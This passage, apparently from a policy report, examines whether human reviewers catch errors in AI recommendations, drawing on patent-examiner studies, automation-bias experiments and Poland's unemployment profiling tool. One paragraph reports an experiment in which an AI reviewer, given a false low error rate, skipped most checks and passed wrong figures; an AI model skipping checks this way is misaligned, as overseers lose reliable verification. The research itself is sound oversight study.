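The proof compares the logarithms of load and capacity. The logarithm of the load rises in a straight line because the load compounds. The logarithm of capacity rises more and more slowly because each year's new staff are a smaller fraction of the existing total. The logarithm of the load minus the logarithm of capacity starts negative, its slope never decreases, and it eventually grows without limit. It therefore crosses zero exactly once, on the date of overload.

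Overload comes after t years, when (1+g)^t = s(1+at). Here g is the annual growth rate of the load, s is the initial ratio of capacity to load, and a is the annual addition to capacity as a share of its starting level. Extra staff at the start increase s, which affects t only through its logarithm. If the load grows at 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by ln 2/ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. Permanently removing 95% of the load would postpone it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth does more: if capacity is flat, halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. This is why Naito favours caps on intake over hiring alone. The benefits office, which needs 50 reviewers now, would need 65 next year and 110 in three years at 30% growth.

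The result doesn't hold if capacity compounds at least as fast as the load. Naito also limits it to fields where errors can cause severe or irreversible harm, no mechanical check can establish that an output is correct, a reviewer or institution is accountable for errors, and anyone can submit material. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals fit this description. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A hospital whose own doctors use AI for diagnosis doesn't fit, because the number of scans depends on the number of patients. Work that a program can verify, such as adding up a household's declared wages, doesn't fit either.

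A benefits office seems to fall somewhere in between. Anyone can apply, but the number of households that might qualify is limited, and they gain little from applying many times. Its shortage of reviewers therefore looks more like a one-off budget problem, which hiring 30 more would solve. That would change if AI made it easy to file long appeals, or if the office's own managers kept increasing V by handing new kinds of decision to the software.

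Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the growth rates are also uncertain. Scientists who started using language models increased their output by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on their field and background, but this was a one-time increase, not an annual rate. There is no direct evidence on whether L is growing. The 2.6-year figure therefore illustrates how little one round of hiring achieves against compound growth and is not a forecast for any particular institution.

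### What patent examiners do with less time

The inequality also assumes that review gets worse when reviewers have less time for each case. Naito's evidence for this comes from the US Patent Office, where a promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets per application. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts to separate the effect of time from the effect of differences between examiners. For applications about artificial intelligence, the allotted time falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade they studied to 23.4 at the highest. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, it falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

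One study followed about 9,000 patent examiners through more than a million applications that the patent office closed between 2002 and 2012, and compared each examiner with their own earlier record. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a technology group, so examiners don't get better inventions when they move up a grade.

As a patent examiner's review time fell by about half, the share of applications the examiner granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, compared with an average grant rate of 68% over the whole period. The 10-point estimate adjusts for years of experience as well as grade. Examiners also appeared to search less, since they contributed a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in the final patent. A smaller share of their objections were that the invention was obvious, which takes especially long to argue because the examiner may have to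 piece together several earlier documents.

The additional patents seem to have been weaker. Frakes and Wasserman studied inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Inventions approved by US examiners at the top grade were 7 percentage points less likely to be approved by both foreign offices than those approved by examiners at the lowest grade. Foreign approval is an imperfect measure of validity, but this result makes it harder to argue that the promoted examiners had simply become better at recognising good inventions.

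The last two promotions reduce supervision as well as review time, so examiners might grant more patents because their work is checked less. Frakes and Wasserman can't fully exclude this, but grant rates also rose after the earlier promotions, where the formal supervision rules stay the same. Higher pay doesn't explain the pattern, because examiners get raises within a grade without losing review time, and their grant rates tended to fall the longer they stayed in a grade.

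Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, addressed some of these doubts by studying drug patents. After a promotion cut an examiner's time per application, the European office also allowed a smaller share of that examiner's "secondary" patents, which cover features such as a drug's dosage or how patients take it. The share fell by about 10 percentage points. There was no such drop for patents on active ingredients, which are easier to search, so examiners may still have had enough time for them. In 2010 the US office gave every examiner two more hours per application, and the signs of validity in secondary patents improved. That change didn't depend on promotions, so it is probably the clearest evidence that the hours themselves matter.

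The active-ingredient result also fits the inequality, because taking time away should do little harm as long as reviewers still have enough.

The benefits office can't use the size of this effect to estimate what its reviewers would catch in 12 minutes, because the examiners were judging applications written by people, not AI recommendations, and had many hours for each one. The direction of the errors is more informative. An examiner who can't find and explain a reason to refuse an application must grant it, so a lack of time pushes decisions towards approval. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, notes that applicants were no more likely to appeal when the examiner who rejected them was short of time.

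A reviewer of AI outputs is in much the same position as a patent examiner if accepting the recommendation takes one click and overriding it requires written reasons. A reviewer who is short of time is then likely to override less often, whatever the software recommends. A patent applicant gets a grant by default, but a food-aid applicant whom the software has flagged may lose the payment by default.

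The patent study also suggests that expertise can't fully make up for a lack of time. The most senior examiners had the fewest hours, and they searched less and granted more than they had before promotion.

Spending more time on review can save more money than it costs. Jotwell reports an estimate that additional review effort at the US Patent Office would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in prosecution and litigation costs. A benefits office might find it harder to justify the extra time to a finance department, because much of the cost of a wrong refusal falls on the applicant and doesn't appear in the office's accounts.

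### How much checking is worth doing when errors are rare?

Better software reduces p, the share of outputs that are wrong, so it seems reasonable to check less. In Lijo's model of how much less, the reviewer chooses the checking time that minimises the total time spent, including time lost later to errors that get through. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile only while p is above about 0.85% (5/(600 − 10)).

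Above that threshold, the best checking time depends on the logarithm of the software's error rate, so every tenfold fall in errors shortens the check by 11.5 minutes. The share of outputs that go out with an error stays at 0.85%, because the reviewer uses each improvement to work faster. Further improvements benefit the people affected only once the software's own error rate is below the threshold and checking has stopped.

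The model can be used to estimate how much harm a missed error must do to justify a given review time at the benefits office. If reviewers find errors at the steady rate that gives 70% in 30 minutes, then 30 minutes is the right length of review only if the harm from missing an error, rather than catching it, is equivalent to about 28 hours of reviewer time. For a 12-minute review, the figure is about 13 hours. An office that allows 12 minutes is therefore acting as if the average missed error, which might be a small overpayment or a family with no money for food, did harm equivalent to less than two working days of reviewer time. Managers who think that figure is too low have a reason to ask for more staff.

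An office that wants to stop checking altogether needs evidence that the error rate is under the threshold. In Lijo's example, 95% confidence requires auditing 352 outputs from the same kind of task and finding no errors.

The model assumes that reviewers know the error rate and stay equally alert even when they rarely find errors. Lijo tested what happens when the first assumption is false, using an AI system as the reviewer. When the instructions gave an error rate of 3% instead of the true 30%, the reviewer skipped most of its checks and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the documents. When given the correct rate, it passed no wrong figures. People might react differently, but an office that relies on a provider's optimistic accuracy figure could similarly assign too few staff to review.

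The second assumption is doubtful for people. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which undergraduates looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and they missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. Taking a majority vote of seven people slightly increased the miss rate at 10%, because most voters tended to miss the same cells. Students sorting images aren't caseworkers reading files, but the result suggests that adding a second or third reviewer may not make up for inattention.

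Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep reviewers consistently vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. Counting only reviewers' hours would therefore understate the cost of supervising a very reliable system.

Better software can still help applicants. Suppose the benefits office could afford full reviews and its software's error rate fell from 5% to 1%. If reviewers still caught 70% of errors, they would miss 36 a month instead of 180. If boredom reduced their detection rate to 40%, they would miss 72, still far fewer than 180. The gain disappears only if the number of applications grows faster than the error rate falls. Naito gives the example of a review agency whose error rate halves while AI triples the number of applications it receives, so harmful approvals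 rise by half.

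## Do reviewers catch AI errors when they have time to look?

Hiring 30 more reviewers would help the benefits office only if they could recognise a wrong recommendation once they had time to read the file. Researchers can test this directly in experiments, where they decide which advice is wrong. The results are mostly discouraging, because people follow much of the bad advice and also reject a good deal of correct advice.

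### Caseworkers with a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a food-aid office. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for SNAP, and gave each of them 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status. Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, answered alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers controlled which suggestions were correct, so the chatbot was 53% accurate for some caseworkers and 100% accurate for others.

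The caseworkers who answered alone got 49% right. They averaged four years' experience, so that is a low score, but the questions were based on errors that auditors find in real SNAP cases, and guessing would have scored only 20% to 25%. Chatbots that were 53% to 73% accurate raised the score by 8 percentage points, and chatbots that were 96% to 100% accurate raised it by 27. Correct suggestions helped most on the hard questions, raising scores from 22%, which is no better than guessing, to 68%.

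Gosciak and colleagues measured the harm from bad advice on the 35 questions for which they had a plausible wrong suggestion. Unaided caseworkers got 38% of these right. A wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 points, to about 20%. On easy questions it cut accuracy by about two thirds, although this result rests on only four questions. Bad advice therefore did the most damage where caseworkers would otherwise have known the answer. On hard questions they were less likely to know the answer in the first place, but they also had little chance of noticing that the advice was wrong. An office with little expertise would benefit most from a good system, but it is also the least able to tell whether the system it bought is good.

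One in five is far below the 70% detection rate assumed for a full review at the benefits office. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a caseworker could see that a suggestion was wrong and still pick another wrong answer. The test was also harder than office work in some ways, because the researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up and chose the most plausible wrong suggestions they had. Caseworkers spent a median of about 37 seconds on a question, and more than a third failed an attention check, though excluding them changed the results little. A state eligibility officer who specialises in SNAP and has the policy manual and half an hour should do better, but the experiment didn't measure how much better.

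The caseworkers also ignored good advice. They scored 76% with chatbots that were 96% to 100% accurate, when accepting every suggestion would have given them at least 96%. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04).

Suppose reviewers at the benefits office could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones and overrode 30% of the software's 12,000 monthly recommendations. They would override 180 of the 600 wrong ones and 3,420 of the 11,400 right ones. Real reviewers presumably do better than chance, but a high override rate is poor evidence of careful review.

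Doctors also fail to get the full benefit of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let some of them consult GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical diagnosis. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little.

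### Advice that discriminates

A reviewer may also need to notice unfair advice, and unfairness is harder to define than a wrong answer about food-aid rules. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

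About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men. With the generic system, the screen could show plus signs beside "Male" and minus signs beside "Female", and the instructions warned that relying on this system might lead to discrimination.

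The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely, choosing the first applicant only about 55% of the time even when the system rated that applicant clearly higher. This weak influence still changed the results. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, those with the fair system showed no gender preference, and those with the generic system favoured men. The fair system did not remove the bias based on nationality.

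Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, and not automation bias. More worryingly, participants did not direct this reluctance mainly at the discriminatory system. The incentives may partly explain this. Most participants would have earned more by following either system than they did by making their own choices, and nobody paid them for being fair. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The gender scores were on the screen, so many participants could probably see the problem but lacked a reason to act on it. That would be a failure of what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions.

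*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a hiring experiment at the University of Washington, found much stronger effects. In it, 528 people in the United States screened CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, they had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Without AI advice, or with balanced advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the simulated AI recommended only one group, participants picked mostly from that group in an estimated 85% to 91% of cases, depending on the job and the group favoured. With more moderate bias, modelled on real language models, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's.

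Differences in study design probably explain much of the gap between 55% and 90%. Gaudeul's applicants differed in age, income, education and interview score, so participants had their own preferences to weigh against the AI's advice. Wilson's four suitable candidates were about equally good and participants had to leave one out, so the AI served as a tie-breaker. Most of Wilson's participants also had little or no hiring experience. The 90% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often recruiters in general accept bad recommendations.

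The experiment also shows a kind of error that reviewers can't detect by looking at one case at a time. Any three of the four good candidates made a defensible shortlist, so a conscientious recruiter could approve every shortlist and find no error. The discrimination appears only when somebody counts the choices across many shortlists. In some conditions, the AI's recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor, so asking reviewers whether they trust a system is a weak way to measure its effect on them.

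### Does expertise protect reviewers?

Experts have a better chance of catching AI errors in clinical studies, because doctors read images for a living and researchers can establish the right answer. AI often helps the doctors. In a crossover study, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans with and without AI. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) attributes 45.5% of the remaining errors to automation bias. The AI therefore misled clinicians in roughly 1.6 of every 100 readings, while the overall error rate fell by about 9 in 100.

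The largest trial in Sánchez's review, MASAI, compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with standard reading by two radiologists among 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI, so the higher detection rate doesn't seem to have come with more missed cancers.

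These trials measure how people and software perform together, and most of the software's advice was good. To test how experts respond to bad advice, researchers have to give them some deliberately. In an older experiment, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller study of nine readers examining brain scans, in which the AI sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Both studies grouped readers by experience.

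| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Scans called normal, no AI | Same scans called normal, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies. The most experienced aneurysm readers called just as many scans normal when the AI had marked something as when it had not, though each group supplied only 30 such ratings. But even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. When the AI was right, the three groups of radiologists scored within three points of each other, so a manager who looked only at those cases would have little reason to pay more for a senior one.

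Those studies concern bad suggestions, but errors of omission, where the AI fails to flag a problem, may be just as serious. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases. Of the cancers the AI missed, they found a median of 71% when reading alone and 39% when reading with the AI. The sample was small and the researchers had filled it with difficult cases, but the result is directly relevant to offices that plan to review only what the software flags.

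Sánchez suggests that AI helps more when a person can easily check its output. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a mammogram within seconds, but checking a full diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. This would explain why AI helped in the screening trials and hardly helped Goh's physicians. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, since no trial has tested it directly. If it is right, a flag that points to one payslip should be much easier to review than a score of 80 for the whole household.

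Wrong advice from people can mislead reviewers too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A second human reviewer who can see the first one's verdict may therefore add less protection than one would expect from an extra signature.

### What happens when errors are rare?

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and the blood cell image experiments described earlier are an example. A likely reason is that people who keep finding nothing stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting a target. A reviewer's targets are the system's errors, so reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of them when the system is more accurate.

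That doesn't usually cancel the benefit of better software. The number of errors that get through is Vp(1−d), where V is the number of outputs, p the share that is wrong and d the detection rate. It falls as long as the miss rate, 1−d, grows by a smaller factor than p shrinks. At the benefits office with full reviews, reviewers miss 30% of errors, so the miss rate can rise at most 3.3-fold, to 100%. If the software's error rate fell fivefold, from 5% to 1%, 120 errors would get through each month instead of 180, even if reviewers caught none. If the error rate fell only to 2%, there would be 240 wrong outputs a month, and reviewers would have to catch more than a quarter of them for fewer than 180 to get through.

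The prevalence effect also complicates the experiments. To collect enough data, researchers include far more errors than a working system would make. In the main part of the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and in the Los Angeles experiment up to 47% were. To study how high prevalence affects radiologists, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used mammograms from a group of women, half of whom had cancer. In the Swedish trial, readers found cancer in about one woman in 150 to 200.

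Laboratory detection rates could be too high, because real reviewers see errors much less often than these participants did and may be less alert. The rates could also be too low, because researchers pick plausible errors, while software in everyday use also makes obvious ones. Comparisons within an experiment, such as between experienced and inexperienced readers, are a safer guide to office work than the detection rate itself.

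### Do the usual remedies work?

Laws mention training more than any other remedy, and the most direct evidence on it is a trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors received error-free recommendations and scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points.

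The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the loss in the cases that contained them was about 28 points. The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, about as long as the hurried reviewers at the benefits office. Every doctor in the Pakistan trial had taken the 20-hour course, so, as Sánchez points out, the trial shows that the training did not make doctors immune to AI errors, but not whether untrained doctors would have done worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions other work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models when they also receive training, but using good advice is a different skill from spotting bad advice.

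Training reviewers takes a moderate amount of time, mostly at the start. Sending all 20 on such a course would take the benefits office 400 hours, a sixth of its capacity for one month.

Shorter interventions have mixed results. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, found that a warning about AI error made people less likely to absorb an AI's bias. But the professionals in the Joint Research Centre study followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one despite a specific warning. Gosciak and colleagues caution that warnings can also reduce trust in correct suggestions, which would have hurt their caseworkers. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a five-minute test of unconscious racial associations before screening CVs. This seemed to raise the selection of candidates who went against racial stereotypes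 by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Explanations did little to help reviewers in the experiments where the AI was biased. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan. Systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points, and adding explanations reduced the loss only to about nine. With a standard model, predictions and explanations together raised accuracy by more than four points. The plus and minus signs in the Joint Research Centre's study were also explanations, but people who saw them followed the discriminatory system no less than the fair one. According to Sánchez, many explanations are approximations that a second program computes after the prediction, and two methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory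 ways. Explanations also add time to every case because reviewers have to read them.

More detailed evidence may help reviewers more than an explanation of the score. In a hiring study reported by BrainFacts, ratings on several factors helped people more than a single score from zero to five. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based personnel selection, found that decision quality depended on how thoroughly people checked the advice. Both results are reasons to give the food-aid officer the wage records themselves, if the officer has time to read them.

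Confidence scores take almost no time to read, which suits a short-staffed office. In the RSNA press release on the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, but the experiment did not test this. Gosciak and colleagues note that such scores can improve trust without improving accuracy when people and models make similar mistakes. Another option is to hide advice that is likely to be wrong. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* found in simulations that this could make a person and a model together more accurate than the person alone. Hiding advice helped most when the person was better than the model, while showing all of it worked better when the model was better. Simulations can't show how people would react to missing advice, and the eye-tracking study gives some reason to worry that they would assume the result was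 clean.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the advice should protect them from being steered by it. Sánchez proposes this order for clinicians but has no data comparing clinicians who work this way with those who don't. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (2026) maps reviews of the field and found that these reviews generally recommend remedies without pooling evidence on whether the remedies work. It does cite an experiment on "cognitive forcing", a family of designs that make people think before they accept an answer.

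Having reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's may produce mixed results. One untested explanation for the small gain in Goh's trial is that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, and writing that impression down could make them more attached to it. The reviewer also needs to be roughly as accurate as the system. The Los Angeles caseworkers were right 49% of the time on their own. If they had answered first and then seen a chatbot that was 96% accurate, they would have disagreed with it on at least 47% of the questions, and the chatbot would have been right in the great majority of those cases.

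This design also takes the most reviewer time of any remedy here. To decide independently, a reviewer must work through the whole case as if there were no software, so the office saves no time on review.

Feedback addresses the near-zero correlation that Gosciak and colleagues found, since people can't learn how accurate a system is unless someone tells them when it was wrong. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they got no such feedback. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the same study for policymakers, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. Neither publication tested whether feedback works. Reading the feedback takes little time, but somebody has to establish the right answer first, and an applicant whom the office wrongly refuses may never come back.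 Seeded test cases avoid this problem because the office knows the answer in advance.

Institutions can easily tell reviewers that they are responsible for the outcome, and many already do. Dratsch suggests that feeling accountable can reduce automation bias. But in the hiring study that BrainFacts describes, reminding people that the final decision was theirs did not help.

### From the laboratory to the office

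Experiments are good at isolating competence, meaning whether a person with a given level of knowledge can tell good advice from bad, but we learn much less from them about caseload. The Pakistani doctors had six cases to diagnose and Wilson's participants had four shortlists, and neither group had more work waiting. The experiments also gave everyone the same time limit, so they can't show how many more errors a reviewer would catch in 30 minutes than in 12. The evidence from patent examiners is still better on that question, even though they weren't reviewing AI.

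Participants were also unusually free to depart from the advice. They didn't have to write a justification or ask a supervisor, and many followed it anyway. Blame could make reviewers more or less careful. A radiologist whose mistake might harm a real patient may look harder than one in a simulation, but an official who expects more trouble for overriding the software than for agreeing with it has a reason to stop looking.

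One recent trial with real patients is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared notes from doctors with and without a chatbot's assistance. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying what the chatbot wrote. But the comparison doesn't show how often they would have caught an error, because it didn't test them with advice known to be wrong.

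Short experiments also can't show what happens to reviewers' skills after months of working with AI. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. When working without AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. This was a before-and-after comparison, so different patients or the time of year could account for some of the drop. If AI caused the drop, a test of reviewers' competence when an office installs its software will overstate what they can catch later.

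## What do reviewers do with AI advice in working public services?

From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into groups, and staff could change any result. In the first six months they changed fewer than one in a hundred. Unlike the participants in most experiments, these reviewers had queues and managers, and a computer recorded each time they changed a result.

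### Poland's three profiles

The tool was a simple points system with no machine learning. The labour ministry presented it as an objective way to match people with help. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, say they learned unofficially that it was also a way to cope with too few staff and too little money for job programmes. Poland's offices therefore already lacked capacity when the tool was introduced.

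The software assigned each person to one of three "profiles of assistance". Profile I was for people with the highest "employment potential", who mostly got help finding vacancies. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of support, including training and subsidised jobs. Profile III was for people with the lowest potential, who couldn't join most programmes. The few schemes meant for them didn't exist everywhere and reached few people where they did. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, puts the shares of people in profiles I, II and III at 2%, 65% and 33%. People had no right to appeal against their profile, so their main protection against a mistake was the counsellor's power to change it.

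Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the profile depended on 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers, such as the person's age, education and time out of work, from the office's records. A client counsellor filled in the other sixteen during an interview by matching what the person said to a fixed list of answers that the person couldn't see. Each answer carried points, which the software used to calculate the person's "distance from labour market" and "job readiness".

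Counsellors could change a profile they disagreed with, but they had to type a justification, and a highlighted message reminded them that the system recorded all changes. Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. About half of them made no changes in the first six months, and no one changed any in almost a third of the offices.

### Why the counsellors rarely objected

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that research on oversight has focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected their surroundings. The study identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological factors that shaped oversight in the Polish offices. Earlier work on the same tool gives examples of each type.

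The policy discouraged overrides. The ministry had introduced the tool to reduce "subjective" decisions by staff, so a counsellor who changed a result was doing what the reform was supposed to prevent. According to the training materials, counsellors could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and answers. This encouraged them to look for dishonest applicants rather than mistakes in the software. Ministry officials could also inspect every change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, list this electronic surveillance among the policy factors that made staff reluctant to override.

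The main organisational problem was time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each client counsellor, and the reform added duties without adding staff. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the sixteen questions. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. One short-staffed office saw 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each, leaving little time for anything else. Many interviews also took place in shared rooms, where people may not want to mention an illness or a criminal record. After such a short interview, a counsellor had little basis for disagreeing with the software, and writing a justification for doing so took more time.

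Counsellors understood their professional role in different ways. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others saw the profile as one part of a broader assessment and sometimes adjusted it to suit the person. In an official evaluation, 44% of staff called the tool useless in their everyday work, so at least some of those who accepted its results probably did so for reasons other than a high opinion of it.

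The technology made accepting a profile quicker than changing it, and the green message made a change look risky. The ministry later added a list of ready-made justifications to encourage corrections. This saved counsellors some typing, but their changes were still recorded.

A 2019 survey gives the clearest evidence that counsellors accepted results they disagreed with. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked one counsellor in each of 190 offices what they did when a profile seemed wrong. Nine per cent never corrected it and another 24% usually didn't. Training these counsellors to spot errors would not have fixed this, because they already thought the profile was wrong.

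On the other hand, 58% said they usually or always corrected a profile that seemed wrong, though people may overstate how often they overrule a computer. This group could still have changed very few profiles overall, if few seemed wrong to them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues also think changes probably became more common after the first months.

Counsellors also influenced the profile before the software calculated it. In at least half of their interviews, 82% reworded the questions and 61% heard an answer that wasn't on the list. The list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, for example. One counsellor recorded it as "too much competition" if the problem was the lack of an address, and as poor job-seeking skills if it was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

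The rate of 0.58% therefore understates how much staff shaped the results. But these workarounds are a poor substitute for review. They left no record that anyone could check, and the ministry couldn't learn from them that its list lacked a category. They could also harm the person, since people assigned to profile III couldn't get most of the help.

Campaigning and legal action, not the reviewers, ended the tool's use. The digital rights group Panoptykon campaigned against it and won access to the algorithm in court, and the country's human rights commissioner challenged the scheme before the Constitutional Tribunal. The Tribunal ruled against it in 2018, and the government dropped it the following year.

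### How to read an override rate

The ministry treated the low number of changes as evidence that the tool worked. It wrote that the profiles had not provoked mass objections from staff, and suggested treating each change as a sign of a wrong classification. But it acknowledged in the same documents that staff avoided making changes, which undermines its argument.

Two imaginary offices show why a low rate proves so little. Each receives 10,000 recommendations and overrides 100 of them.

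| | Office A accepts | Office A overrides | Office B accepts | Office B overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System is right | 9,870 | 10 | 8,990 | 10 |
| System is wrong | 30 | 90 | 910 | 90 |

Both offices have an override rate of 1%, and 90% of each office's overrides are correct. But office A has an accurate system and careful reviewers, who correct 75% of its errors. Office B has a poor system, and its reviewers correct only 9% of the errors. After review, office A makes 40 wrong decisions and office B makes 920.

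If r is the override rate, q the share of overrides that are right and p the system's error rate, then reviewers correct a share of its errors equal to

rq/p.

This may be lower than the detection rate, because some reviewers recognise an error and leave it alone, as many Polish counsellors did. Even when q is unknown, it can't be more than 1, so reviewers can't have corrected more than r/p of the errors.

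In Poland, counsellors overrode the tool in 0.58% of cases. If the tool was wrong in 5% of cases, they corrected at most 12% of its errors. They could have corrected at least half only if it was wrong in less than 1.2% of cases.

Such a low error rate is hard to believe. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the designers had used a type of model meant for hidden traits that affect test answers, such as mathematical ability. For unemployed people, this meant assuming that a hidden "distance" from the labour market influenced their age and where they lived. The designers also ignored measurement error when they divided people into profiles, so someone near a boundary could easily be put in the wrong profile.

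Nobody can calculate the exact error rate, though, because "employment potential" can't be observed. Many other countries' tools predict whether a person will still be out of work after a certain period, which officials can later check. The Polish ministry had no such outcome to compare with its profiles. An institution in that position can't learn whether overrides were right by counting them.

A high override rate can also be a problem. In yes-or-no decisions, overriding the AI reduces total errors only if more than half of the overrides are right.

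### VioGén and RisCanvi in Spain

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes a version in which an officer interviewed the woman and marked 39 risk factors as present or absent. A formula then turned the answers into one of five risk levels, which affected how much protection she received. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that women with low scores mainly got follow-up calls, while a high score could bring police patrols and an extreme one could bring round-the-clock surveillance.

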